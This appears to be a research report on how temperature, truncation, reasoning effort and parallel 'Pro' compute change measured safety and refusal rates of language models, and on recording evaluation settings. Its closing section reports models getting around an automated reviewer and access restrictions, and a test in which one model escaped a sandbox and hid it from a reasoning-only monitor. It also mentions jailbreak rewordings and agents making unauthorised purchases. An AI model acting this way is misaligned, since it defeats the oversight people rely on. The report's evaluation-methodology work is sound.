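| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, 7B and 8B | Less safe; top-p and top-k made little difference |
| Chen and colleagues | The same sizes after safety training | Less safe, especially above 0.8 on jailbreaks; top-p and top-k had milder effects |
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | Less safe on average at 0.7 than at 0, with overlapping error bands |
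| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | No discernible effect between 0 and 0.7 |
| Latif and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | Nearly flat to 1.0, less safe at 1.3, then a partial fall at 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 API models | Average rates within a model differed by 0.3 to 2.5 points between 0.4 and 1.3 |

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the groups did not all measure the same thing. For the 7B model, Jiang and colleagues report that the share of prompts with five safe responses out of five fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. At temperature 0 the five responses are nearly identical, so this share is close to the share of individual responses that are safe. As the temperature rises, the responses vary more and the score tends to fall, even if the average safety rate stays the same. Jiang and colleagues describe a general decline in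 safety, but this drop would partly reflect greater variation between responses to the same prompt.

Differences between training runs can also hide a temperature effect or look like one. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested it on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Models trained with one Llama recipe complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. The researchers note that a team that had trained only one model might have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

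In the OLMo results, the measured change in safety depends heavily on the range of temperatures and on the judge. Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench and 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, another safety benchmark, with top-p fixed at 0.9. The first two rows of results below use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The last two use SORRY-Bench's own judge and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier.

| Benchmark and judge | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | T = 1.6 |
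|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| AILuminate, Claude judge | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, own judge | 14.7% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| AILuminate, Llama Guard | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Up to a temperature of 1.0, the Claude judge rated between 3.0% and 3.9% of SORRY-Bench answers unsafe. Latif and colleagues got those same two figures from two greedy-decoding runs of the same model, so the range is no wider than the gap between two supposedly identical tests. At 1.3, the number of answers rated unsafe more than doubled with the Claude judge but fell by almost two-thirds with SORRY-Bench's judge. By 1.6, the text had degenerated and SORRY-Bench's judge found no compliance, so a tester who relied on that judge alone could have recorded broken output as perfectly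 safe.

Changing the truncation rule at T = 1.0 had little effect. The Claude judge's figures ranged from 3.0% to 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and from 6.0% to 6.4% on AILuminate across top-p, top-k and min-p. This fits what Jiang and colleagues found, but some untested prompts and settings could still have a sudden threshold like the one in the burglary example.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models, and for 15 of them the unsafe-response rate varied by less than 1.6 percentage points between settings. The exception was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which varied by 2.5 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the settings, with rates ranging from 2.3% to 28.1% across all configurations. Zhang and colleagues write that higher-temperature configurations were consistently less safe, but of the three settings they tried on Claude 3 Haiku, the safest had a temperature of 1.0.

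Lowering the temperature can also cause individual failures. In an anecdotal example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering it from the default of 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. One would expect this when the model is more likely to comply than to refuse.

### How an average can hold still while prompts flip

Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gives an unsafe response to prompt i. The unsafe-response rate for a set of prompts is the average of the pᵢ. The probability that prompt i flips at least once in n independent runs is

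1 − pᵢⁿ − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

This is zero when pᵢ is 0 or 1 and highest when pᵢ is 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same average but very different flip rates, as in these invented cases with 100 prompts and five runs.

| Behaviour on the 100 prompts | Unsafe-response rate | Flip rate | Prompts with at least one unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 always fail, 90 never fail | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
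| 20 fail half the time, 80 never fail | 10% | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| All 100 fail a tenth of the time | 10% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

A higher temperature makes compliance more likely on prompts like the plain burglary request and less likely on prompts like the disguised one. If the two changes cancel out, the average compliance rate stays the same.

The same cancellation can happen when a tester runs each of N prompts once before a change and once after it. If b responses go from unsafe to safe and c go from safe to unsafe, the unsafe rate changes by (c − b)/N, but the share of responses that changed is (b + c)/N. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reports this pattern in social bias tests of 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the aggregate score, because about as many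 flipped in each direction. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. The experiment changed the precision of the weights rather than the decoding settings, but the same arithmetic applies.

The average rate of unsafe responses is the right measure for estimating how many ordinary users will receive. If a million people each send one request, and those requests resemble the test set, the expected number of unsafe responses is a million times that rate, regardless of how the failures are spread across prompts.

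Per-prompt measures matter more when someone can try again, because an attacker needs only one success. Larsen examined the 454 model-prompt pairs in which at least one of the 20 runs had ended in full compliance. The median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two, and 69% of the pairs would produce compliance within five. A service that draws several answers and chooses among them also makes several attempts, even if the user means no harm. For a short list of especially dangerous requests, a developer will usually want results for each prompt, since an average across hundreds of milder ones could hide a single prompt's failure.

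A flip rate tends to rise with the number of runs, so a rate over five runs is not comparable with one over 20. It also excludes prompts that a model answers every time, so a more stable model may still refuse less often. In Larsen's tests, Gemma 3 12B was the most stable model but had the lowest refusal rate, 78.6%. Qwen 3 8B was among the least stable and refused 92.5% of the time.

In the API models, too, changing the settings barely moved the average rate of unsafe responses but fairly often changed which prompts drew them. When Zhang and colleagues compared each model's settings prompt by prompt, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.76.

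### Reasoning effort

Changes to reasoning settings have shifted measured safety more than changes to temperature, and in both directions. The largest shifts came from switching reasoning off. Chen and colleagues did this with three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and measured how often each failed to refuse harmful requests. On StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that violate usage policies, the 7B model's rate fell from 70.9% to 3.1%, and the 14B model's fell from 53.7% to 0.5%. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the 7B model's rate fell from 79.6% to 24.8%. The 7B model also became much worse at mathematics, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition dropped from 50.0% to 19.3%.

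Shortening reasoning improved safety less reliably than turning it off. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cap on reasoning from 1,024 tokens to a handful, the rate of unsafe responses fell fairly steadily on StrongReject, but on WildJailbreak it stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped only when almost no reasoning remained. A provider that lowers reasoning effort to save money therefore cannot assume that it will get any of the safety benefit of turning reasoning off.

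The percentages depend heavily on the judge. The 8B model with reasoning on failed to refuse 32.3% of StrongReject requests when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The figure for the same model and test set was 52.9% in another of the paper's experiments, which used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. A disagreement of that size can't explain the 7B model's fall from 70.9% to 3.1%, but smaller differences would be hard to interpret.

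Jiang and colleagues found that three alternatives to the default reasoning setting made DeepSeek-R1 models' responses safer: an empty reasoning section, a very short one, and an extended one in which the software kept the model reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or used 10,000 tokens. The empty section worked best. The researchers suggest that extended reasoning gave the models time to notice and correct a dangerous line of thought, and that the empty section prevented one from starting.

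The separate labels for reasoning and answers offer some support. On StrongReject, about 4% of answers were unsafe when the reasoning before them was safe, compared with 61% when the reasoning was unsafe. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 12% and 82%. These are correlations, however, and a difficult prompt could cause both the unsafe reasoning and the unsafe answer.

Latif and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Qwen3, whose thinking mode users can switch on and off without changing the weights. They tested four sizes of the model on 1,636 prompts from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, collecting one greedy response to each prompt. The table shows the share of final answers that the Claude judge rated unsafe on both sets of prompts, and compliance on SORRY-Bench under that benchmark's own judge.

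| Qwen3 size | Claude judge, thinking off | Claude judge, thinking on | SORRY-Bench judge, thinking off | SORRY-Bench judge, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.1% | 58.6% |

Thinking made every model size less safe under both judges, but for the 8B model the measured increase in unsafe responses was 1.7 points with one judge and 21.5 with the other. The smaller increase narrowly missed statistical significance. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer gave harmful help, the increases grew to between 5.2 and 13.4 points. Showing users the reasoning therefore exposes them to more unsafe text than the final answers alone.

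xAI's Grok models appear to give fewer unsafe responses when they reason. Zhang and colleagues tested two reasoning variants and two non-reasoning ones, each at four settings. The English unsafe-response rate averaged 35.4% over the eight non-reasoning configurations and 22.0% over all 16, which implies about 8.6% for the eight with reasoning. The API offers the variants as separate models, so they may differ in training as well as in how much they reason.

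Training may explain why the results point in different directions. After Chen and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek model to make its safety decision before it starts to reason, it failed to refuse 3.4% of StrongReject requests with reasoning on, close to the original model's 3.1% with reasoning off. It also kept most of its mathematical ability. A developer therefore cannot infer how changing reasoning effort will affect one model from how it affected another. None of these four studies tested the graded levels, such as "low" to "max", that commercial APIs offer. They compared reasoning with no reasoning, or forced reasoning to a particular length.

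### Watermarks, output formats and protected refusals

Some services change token choice in ways that a temperature sweep does not cover, such as watermarking. A sampling-based watermark uses a secret key to steer token choice so that software can later recognise the text. Some designs preserve each token's probability when averaged over keys, while others favour part of the vocabulary, so their effects on refusals may differ.

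Format-constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format, such as JSON. If the reply has to start with a brace, the model cannot open with "Sorry" and can refuse only where the format allows it. The experiments above did not vary watermarks or output formats, so the small temperature effects they found are not evidence that changing either one is safe.

A decoding procedure can also protect refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first decodes greedily and checks whether the reply begins as a refusal. If it does, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the software starts again with ordinary high-temperature sampling. This prevents a high temperature from undoing a refusal that greedy decoding would have given, but it doesn't protect against disguised requests that the model would answer even under greedy decoding.

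### Evidence on frontier models

Little public evidence shows how these settings affect the most capable models. Most of the temperature sweeps described here used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The API models in the study by Zhang and colleagues were mainly small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash.

Latif and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 at only one setting each. Under the Claude judge, these models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers did not fix a temperature, set OpenAI's reasoning effort or record the exact model snapshots behind the APIs. The low rates may not hold under other conditions. When the team reworded the SORRY-Bench requests as logical appeals, Opus 4.8's compliance rose from 23.2% to 58.5% under the benchmark's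 own judge. This was a change of prompt, not of settings, but it shows that a model with a low unsafe rate in one test can fail much more often in another.

Testing at default settings is common in larger comparisons too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) used each open model's suggested settings, including a temperature of 0.6 for one version of Qwen3-Next and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. This is a sensible way to estimate what users will see by default, but it cannot show whether a difference in results comes from the models themselves or from their temperatures.

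Outside researchers can no longer run a temperature sweep on several leading models because the APIs reject the parameter. They can still vary reasoning effort on many of these models, and the experiments on smaller models suggest that this setting is more urgent to test.

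## Recording the settings a model was evaluated under

Latif and colleagues did not record which snapshot of GPT-5.5 they tested or fix its reasoning effort, so nobody can now repeat that test exactly. Similarly, when someone proposes a new temperature or a lower reasoning effort, a developer's engineers can compare the new configuration with the signed-off one only if somebody recorded the signed-off settings.

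### What a usable record contains

The record has to identify the model, which a product name does not do reliably. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the earlier version in Codex, its coding agent. Both had the same name, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month. Anyone who holds the weights can instead record a hash of the weight file, a short string that changes if any part of the file does. API customers can't compute one, so they need to record the most specific model identifier the provider offers, plus the date.

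The record should include the version of the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text, because engines can apply truncation rules in different orders. It should also include numerical precision, since four-bit weights nearly doubled one small model's unsafe-response rate in Prasad and Pal's experiment. Another setting to record is the chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, because two engines with different templates will turn the same conversation into different input.

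Testers should record the exact wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models on simulated office work, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%.

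The record also includes the decoding settings: temperature, each truncation rule and the order in which they apply, penalties, token limits and reasoning effort. Reasoning effort can affect how much a safety result can be trusted. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested Astra, the model's reasoning contained references to being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" level and 50.6% at "max". A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

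The record should state both the number of samples and the rule for combining them. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think gives a pass@8 score on a physics benchmark and an average over eight runs for a chemistry olympiad. Pass@8 is the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts. Both scores use eight samples, but only under pass@8 does a single success earn full credit for a problem. The record should also include the seeds and, if a selector chose among the samples, the selector's version.

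The entry for the judge should include its version, instructions and scoring rule. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* took the majority of nine verdicts from its judge model and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some capability tests to get an upper bound on what a model could do. A reader who didn't know this rule could mistake a rise in refusals for a rise in dangerous ability.

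Finally, the record should list the active safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place when a prompt set off Anthropic's filters. Claude Code, which some outside testers used, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Through the API, the same prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Some answers credited to Fable 5 could therefore have come from another model.

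### An illustrative record

The record below describes the sign-off test of an invented chatbot. All the values are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | advice-14b, hash beginning 7c41e09b |
| Inference engine | ExampleServe 4.2.1 |
| Precision | 16-bit weights and cache |
| Chat template | Version 3, hash beginning 52d0aa17 |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text attached |
| Temperature | 0.7 |
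| Truncation and order | Temperature first, then top-p 0.95; top-k and min-p off |
| Penalties | All off |
| Token limit | 4,096 for reasoning and reply together; three replies reached it |
| Reasoning effort | Low, set in the request |
| Samples | 200 per prompt, each scored separately |
| Selector | None |
| Seeds | 1 to 200 |
| Judge | judge-8b, version 2.0, temperature 0; partial help counts as unsafe |
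| Safeguards | Input and output filters off |
| Date and tester | 9 November 2026, internal safety team |

Writing out "none" or "off" is worthwhile because a blank could mean that the setting was off, that the software used a default or that the tester forgot to record it.

Suppose the test set includes the plain burglary request from earlier, and the model complies with it 2% of the time at a temperature of 1 without truncation. The sign-off test found no compliance in 200 draws. An engineer later raises the temperature to 1 on a new server, where top-p happens to be 1, and finds four compliant replies in 200 draws.

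With the full record, she can see that two settings changed and that the temperature change was harmless. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 still removes the compliant token, so restoring that value solves the problem.

If the record had no truncation line, the old top-p might also have been 1. The model would then have complied 0.4% of the time at T = 0.7, and 200 draws would have shown no compliance 46% of the time, so the old result would fit that setting too. The engineer would probably blame the temperature, the only change she could see, and put it back to 0.7. The service would then comply about once in 260 requests, whereas the signed-off one never did.

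After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told her that the higher score reflected a reasoning level that it does not sell for Sol, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. Both scores may be accurate, but a reader can't tell which describes the product unless the reasoning level is reported with them.

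The announcement also included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum suits a capability test, but the maximum may come from a different effort level on each benchmark, so there may be no single configuration a customer can use that produces all the scores. For refusals, reporting the best score at any effort would hide the effort levels at which the model refuses least.

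### Defaults that come with the weights

Many open-weight models come with a small text file called generation_config.json, in which the developer stores recommended settings. An invented example might read:

`{"temperature": 0.6, "top_k": 20, "top_p": 0.95}`

If a request does not specify a temperature, the engine can take the value from this file or, if the file has none, from its own defaults. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* got the suggested settings for its 32 open models this way, running them on vLLM, a widely used engine.

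A model's default decoding settings are in a separate file from its weights. Someone can edit that file, or a host can ignore it, without changing the hash of the weights. A safety record should therefore include the file's own hash and the values that the engine actually used, rather than listing a setting only as "default", because someone may later change the default value.

Outside testers of closed models often cannot record every setting. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the provider, a temperature of 1, a limit of 128,000 output tokens and maximum effort, but gives top-p and top-k only as "Default". Only the provider can complete the record, because it knows those values as well as the engine and precision.

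### Temperature 0 or the recommended settings

In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing style affects refusals in Bengali. They queried 18 models with top-p at 1 and no system prompt. Huang's group had shown in 2023 how much decoding settings alone could change some open models' behavior, so Islam's team set the temperature to 0 to isolate the model's decision from sampling noise. Requests in the style of a formal newspaper report drew unsafe or partly unsafe answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for casual messages. The models ran under the same settings for both styles, so a difference in temperature cannot explain the gap.

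However, greedy decoding does not quite isolate a decision. In the earlier example, the model gave one stock refusal 40% of the time and three compliant replies 20% of the time each. If all four began with different tokens, greedy decoding would always refuse, although the model complies in 60% of ordinary draws. Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable, as Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0 showed. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that temperature 0 does not replace an uncertainty analysis, and they add confidence intervals.

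Testers also cannot use a greedy test to estimate how often users will receive unsafe answers from a service that samples at a temperature of 0.7 or 1. They cannot run a greedy test at all on models whose APIs reject the required setting, such as Claude Opus 5.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* evaluates models under their suggested settings, on the grounds that most requests use them. Such results describe default use but are less informative about a host that has chosen its own values.

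The two conventions can give very different figures for the same model. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) reworded 100 harmful requests into other grammatical forms, such as questions and conditionals. They sampled with each model's own generation settings and chat template, capped replies at 300 tokens and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. For Gemma 2 2B, the most effective form raised the success rate by 60 percentage points under these settings, compared with 24 points under greedy decoding. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the number of attempts also changed, but it does show that a greedy test can badly understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

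A sign-off applies to a service, so the main test should use the settings the service will use. Adding a greedy run takes little compute because it needs only one response per prompt. Its results are nearly repeatable, so it can help engineers notice an unintended change in the weights or the template.

### What developers disclose

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how seven developers reported their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI described using tools and repeated sampling in some tests, and both tested a "helpful-only" version of the model without safety mitigations. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned none of this. xAI and two Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, reported no such tests.

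Even the two fuller reports were hard to compare. For cybersecurity challenges, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI reported pass@12. A model that solves a challenge in 5% of independent attempts scores 46% at pass@12 and 79% at pass@30. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, OpenAI reported consensus@32, the accuracy of the most common of 32 answers.

Developers' 2026 documents give more detail, but how much varies. OpenAI's Astra card gives the conditions of many individual tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, summarises the method behind the card's coding scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports safety and capability tests, which is an advance on 2025. Google publishes safety results in model cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and describes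 benchmark methods in separate documents, such as *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Developer and model | Settings given for at least some tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning effort, number of attempts, whether safeguards were active, presence of a confirmation policy, one monitor model |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Maximum effort, default sampling and five-trial averages for coding benchmarks |
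| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash | API model identifier, single attempts and default sampling for capability benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | None for the safety results |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Single-agent or multi-agent mode, final checkpoint, capability tests run before safeguards |
| DeepSeek, as of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison | No tests reported |

The Grok card gives no temperature, top-p, token limit, reasoning effort, sample count or seeds. It does show why a record should state whether the model ran in single-agent or multi-agent mode. With user jailbreaks, Grok 4.20 violated the policy in 1% of cases in single-agent mode and 2% in multi-agent mode. For harmful agentic tasks, prompt injection and dangerous capabilities, xAI reports only single-agent results.

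Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports safety results as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. On text prompts, the newer model scored 1.17 percentage points worse, though Google's reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The card omits the underlying rates and the decoding settings, and refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for the evaluation approach. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing only temperature and top-p moved some models' average rates by about as much. Readers would therefore need to know that both versions ran under the same settings. Google has published newer cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index.

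An open-weight developer may publish its recommended settings in a configuration file that anyone can read, but report no safety tests. In that case, there are no safety results to link those settings to.

### Corrections after publication

On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, which tests the quality and safety of health advice. It said the change was to "correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The revised scores, out of 100, are 64.7 on the version for clinicians, 58.3 on the main test, 36.6 on its hard subset and 95.5 on the consensus subset.

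Neither the change log entry nor the note beside the results identifies the misconfigured setting or gives the old values. The fault may not have involved decoding, but HealthBench scores are sensitive to anything that changes the length of a reply, because OpenAI adjusts them for length. On the clinicians' version, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 points. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A different effort level or token limit could change both answer quality and the size of the deduction.

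OpenAI had explained an earlier change more fully. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it said that it had adopted a new implementation of HealthBench and recomputed previous models' scores, and warned that these might differ from the scores in older cards. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected the reported effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from "max" to "high". Readers can act on this correction because it names the setting. It also shows that the highest effort level does not always give the best result.

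### Reporting standards

The NIST guide to configuration management described earlier dates from 2011, so it does not list fields for testing a language model. Regulators may see details that the public does not, for instance in the Model Report that the EU's code of practice requires.

Some researchers want fuller public reporting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wants companies to report what changed about an assessment whenever they revise a score. A developer that kept a full record of each run could easily do this by publishing the fields that differ between the old and new records.

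## How labs have handled changed settings at and after release

Since 2025, OpenAI has sold several of its reasoning models in two versions, an ordinary one and a slower, more expensive one called Pro. Both run the same underlying model, but Pro uses parallel test-time compute. Pro's settings therefore differ from those used in the ordinary model's safety tests, and OpenAI has had to decide with each release how much testing to repeat.

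### OpenAI's Pro models

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3 because the two shared an underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gave a fuller explanation. The company considered the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not rerun the tests.

OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran its biological evaluations on GPT-5 Pro as well. It said it did this because parallel compute can raise scores on some tests, and because the ordinary GPT-5 was already near the "High" threshold, where a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The extra tests produced no alarming result. The system card identifies the best-scoring configuration on three of the five biological tests, and it was never Pro. OpenAI had in any case decided to treat GPT-5 as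 High, as a precaution.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without their own system cards. For GPT-5.5, it again used the standard model's results as a proxy for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting "could materially impact" the risks or the safeguards needed.

| Model | Release | Published safety evidence for Pro |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | A reference to o3's card |
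| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | The ordinary model's results as proxies, plus biological tests on Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No card of its own; the GPT-5.4 card covered the Thinking version |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | The ordinary model's results as proxies, plus selected tests on Pro |

The table lists only what OpenAI published. The company may have run tests on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without releasing the results.

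### The case for testing the system

Two outside researchers criticised the GPT-5.4 Pro release in March 2026, arguing that OpenAI had published no safety tests of the model. They argued that it was probably the best in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They had found the problem by accident when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The scores were much higher than they expected, and they could find no official safety results for comparison.

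The pair later corrected their claim that the missing cards were a recent lapse that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had also released o3-pro without a card, and others had complained at the time. The pair also came to think that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it, not a separate model. They stood by their main recommendation that a small independent team should test such systems soon after release. They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mostly because OpenAI's filters also cover it.

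Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote about o3-pro that the point of calling the document a *system* card is that the model isn't the only thing that matters. He allowed that a full assessment of o3-pro might have been a poor use of time, but thought OpenAI should have said so. OpenAI did roughly that in the GPT-5 card two months later.

### The case for relying on the ordinary model's tests

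OpenAI has published only a short version of its reasoning, but others have expanded on it. They argue that a developer should test a model on the assumption that users will wrap it in whatever software gets the most out of it. In their view, a model that is still safe under that assumption is safe under any wrapper, including Pro. They also note that API customers can build a rough copy of Pro anyway by requesting many answers and asking a model to choose the best.

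This argument holds only if the original tests drew out at least as much ability as Pro does. OpenAI's reason for the GPT-5 exception implies that some of them did not, since the ordinary model's score is not an upper limit if parallel compute can raise it.

A weaker version of the argument survives. Let s be the ordinary model's score on a test, u the gain from the Pro setting, and t the score that would change the company's decision. The ordinary result is an adequate proxy as long as

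s + u < t

This fits what OpenAI did with GPT-5. It tested Pro in the one area where it said that s was close to t.

On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%, so u was about 7 points. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if a model beat GPT-5.4's score of 31.0% by 30 points. Pro beat it by only 8.3 points, so using GPT-5.5's score as a proxy for Pro's would have led to the right decision.

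The second check was much closer. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert consensus of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%, beating the experts by one question. Anyone relying on the ordinary model's result would have wrongly placed Pro below the experts. This made no practical difference because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology, but a developer without that precaution could have missed a threshold.

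Outside tests of GPT-5.5 suggest that u can be larger in cybersecurity. On expert-level tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured a success rate of 66.7% (±16 points) for single attempts and 90.5% (±13 points) for at least one success in five attempts. A service that ran five attempts and always recognised a successful one would gain about 24 points. The institute also found that scores were still rising at its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so its tests did not show the model's maximum performance either.

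The way a test is scored can close this gap in advance. For hacking challenges, OpenAI reported pass@12, which is the score a perfect selector would get from 12 attempts. A model that solves a challenge in 20% of single attempts would score 93%. A Pro setting that only chooses among 12 or fewer attempts cannot do better, although one that combines ideas from several attempts might. To rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 with large amounts of test-time compute and with software that checked the model's progress in stages. The case for using proxies is therefore fairly strong in cybersecurity, but it is weaker in biology, where many tests still use single attempts. When OpenAI tested the later GPT-6 Sol against the High threshold, it scored three of the four biological tests on single attempts.

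### Refusals under Pro

This reasoning does not apply to refusals. A test that draws out a model's full ability gives an upper limit on what the model can do, but a selector may return unsafe replies more often than a test of single replies found.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on deliberately difficult conversations from real use. In the violent crime category, 97.9% of responses were safe and 2.1% were unsafe. If Pro drew eight answers and returned one (eight is an invented number), its unsafe rate could be as high as 16.8%, because best-of-N can multiply the probability of an unsafe answer by at most N. The rate could also be lower than 2.1% if the selector favours safe answers and the failures are scattered across prompts. A lower rate seems more likely, since OpenAI has every reason to choose a selector that favours answers that comply with its policies. However, the published table for these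 conversations includes results for GPT-5.5 but not for Pro, so readers cannot check this.

The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards describe Pro as a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, which could mean choosing one answer or merging several. The limit of N times applies only if Pro chooses one answer. A merged answer might contain harmful details that no single attempt included, or it might omit details that only one attempt contained.

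Because customers can build their own Pro, launching it adds less new risk than it seems to. But it also means the ordinary model's sign-off should already cover repeated sampling with a selector that OpenAI did not choose. A customer who wants forbidden answers would use a selector that favors answers complying with the request. OpenAI now runs a jailbreak test that comes close to this case. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

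### Maximum effort on GPT-6 Astra

Many of the alignment results in the GPT-6 Astra card were measured at the highest reasoning effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its actions, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. When a warning or an access restriction stood in the way of a task, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

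Maximum effort is a sensible choice for these tests, because a model that works longer has more opportunities to look for a way around a restriction, but it is not the worst case for every risk. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to escape from a sandbox and disable a monitoring process while doing ordinary coding work. At low effort, Astra was better at hiding the escape from a monitor that read only its reasoning. It wrote more at higher effort and was more likely to mention the secret task. A second monitor, which also saw the model's actions, caught every successful escape.

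Alignment results are also harder to interpret at the highest effort setting, because good behaviour there may partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research found more signs of this awareness in Astra at "max" than at "xhigh".

Low effort does not guarantee low capability either. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, which would inflate the score. For its most demanding cybersecurity assessment, OpenAI ran Astra at the other end of the range, "Ultra" effort, with up to 64 subagents (copies that take on parts of the task). Experts supervised without giving it ideas. Astra got through a browser's defences in 29 hours, but that version of the browser turned out to lack some protections, and Astra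 needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

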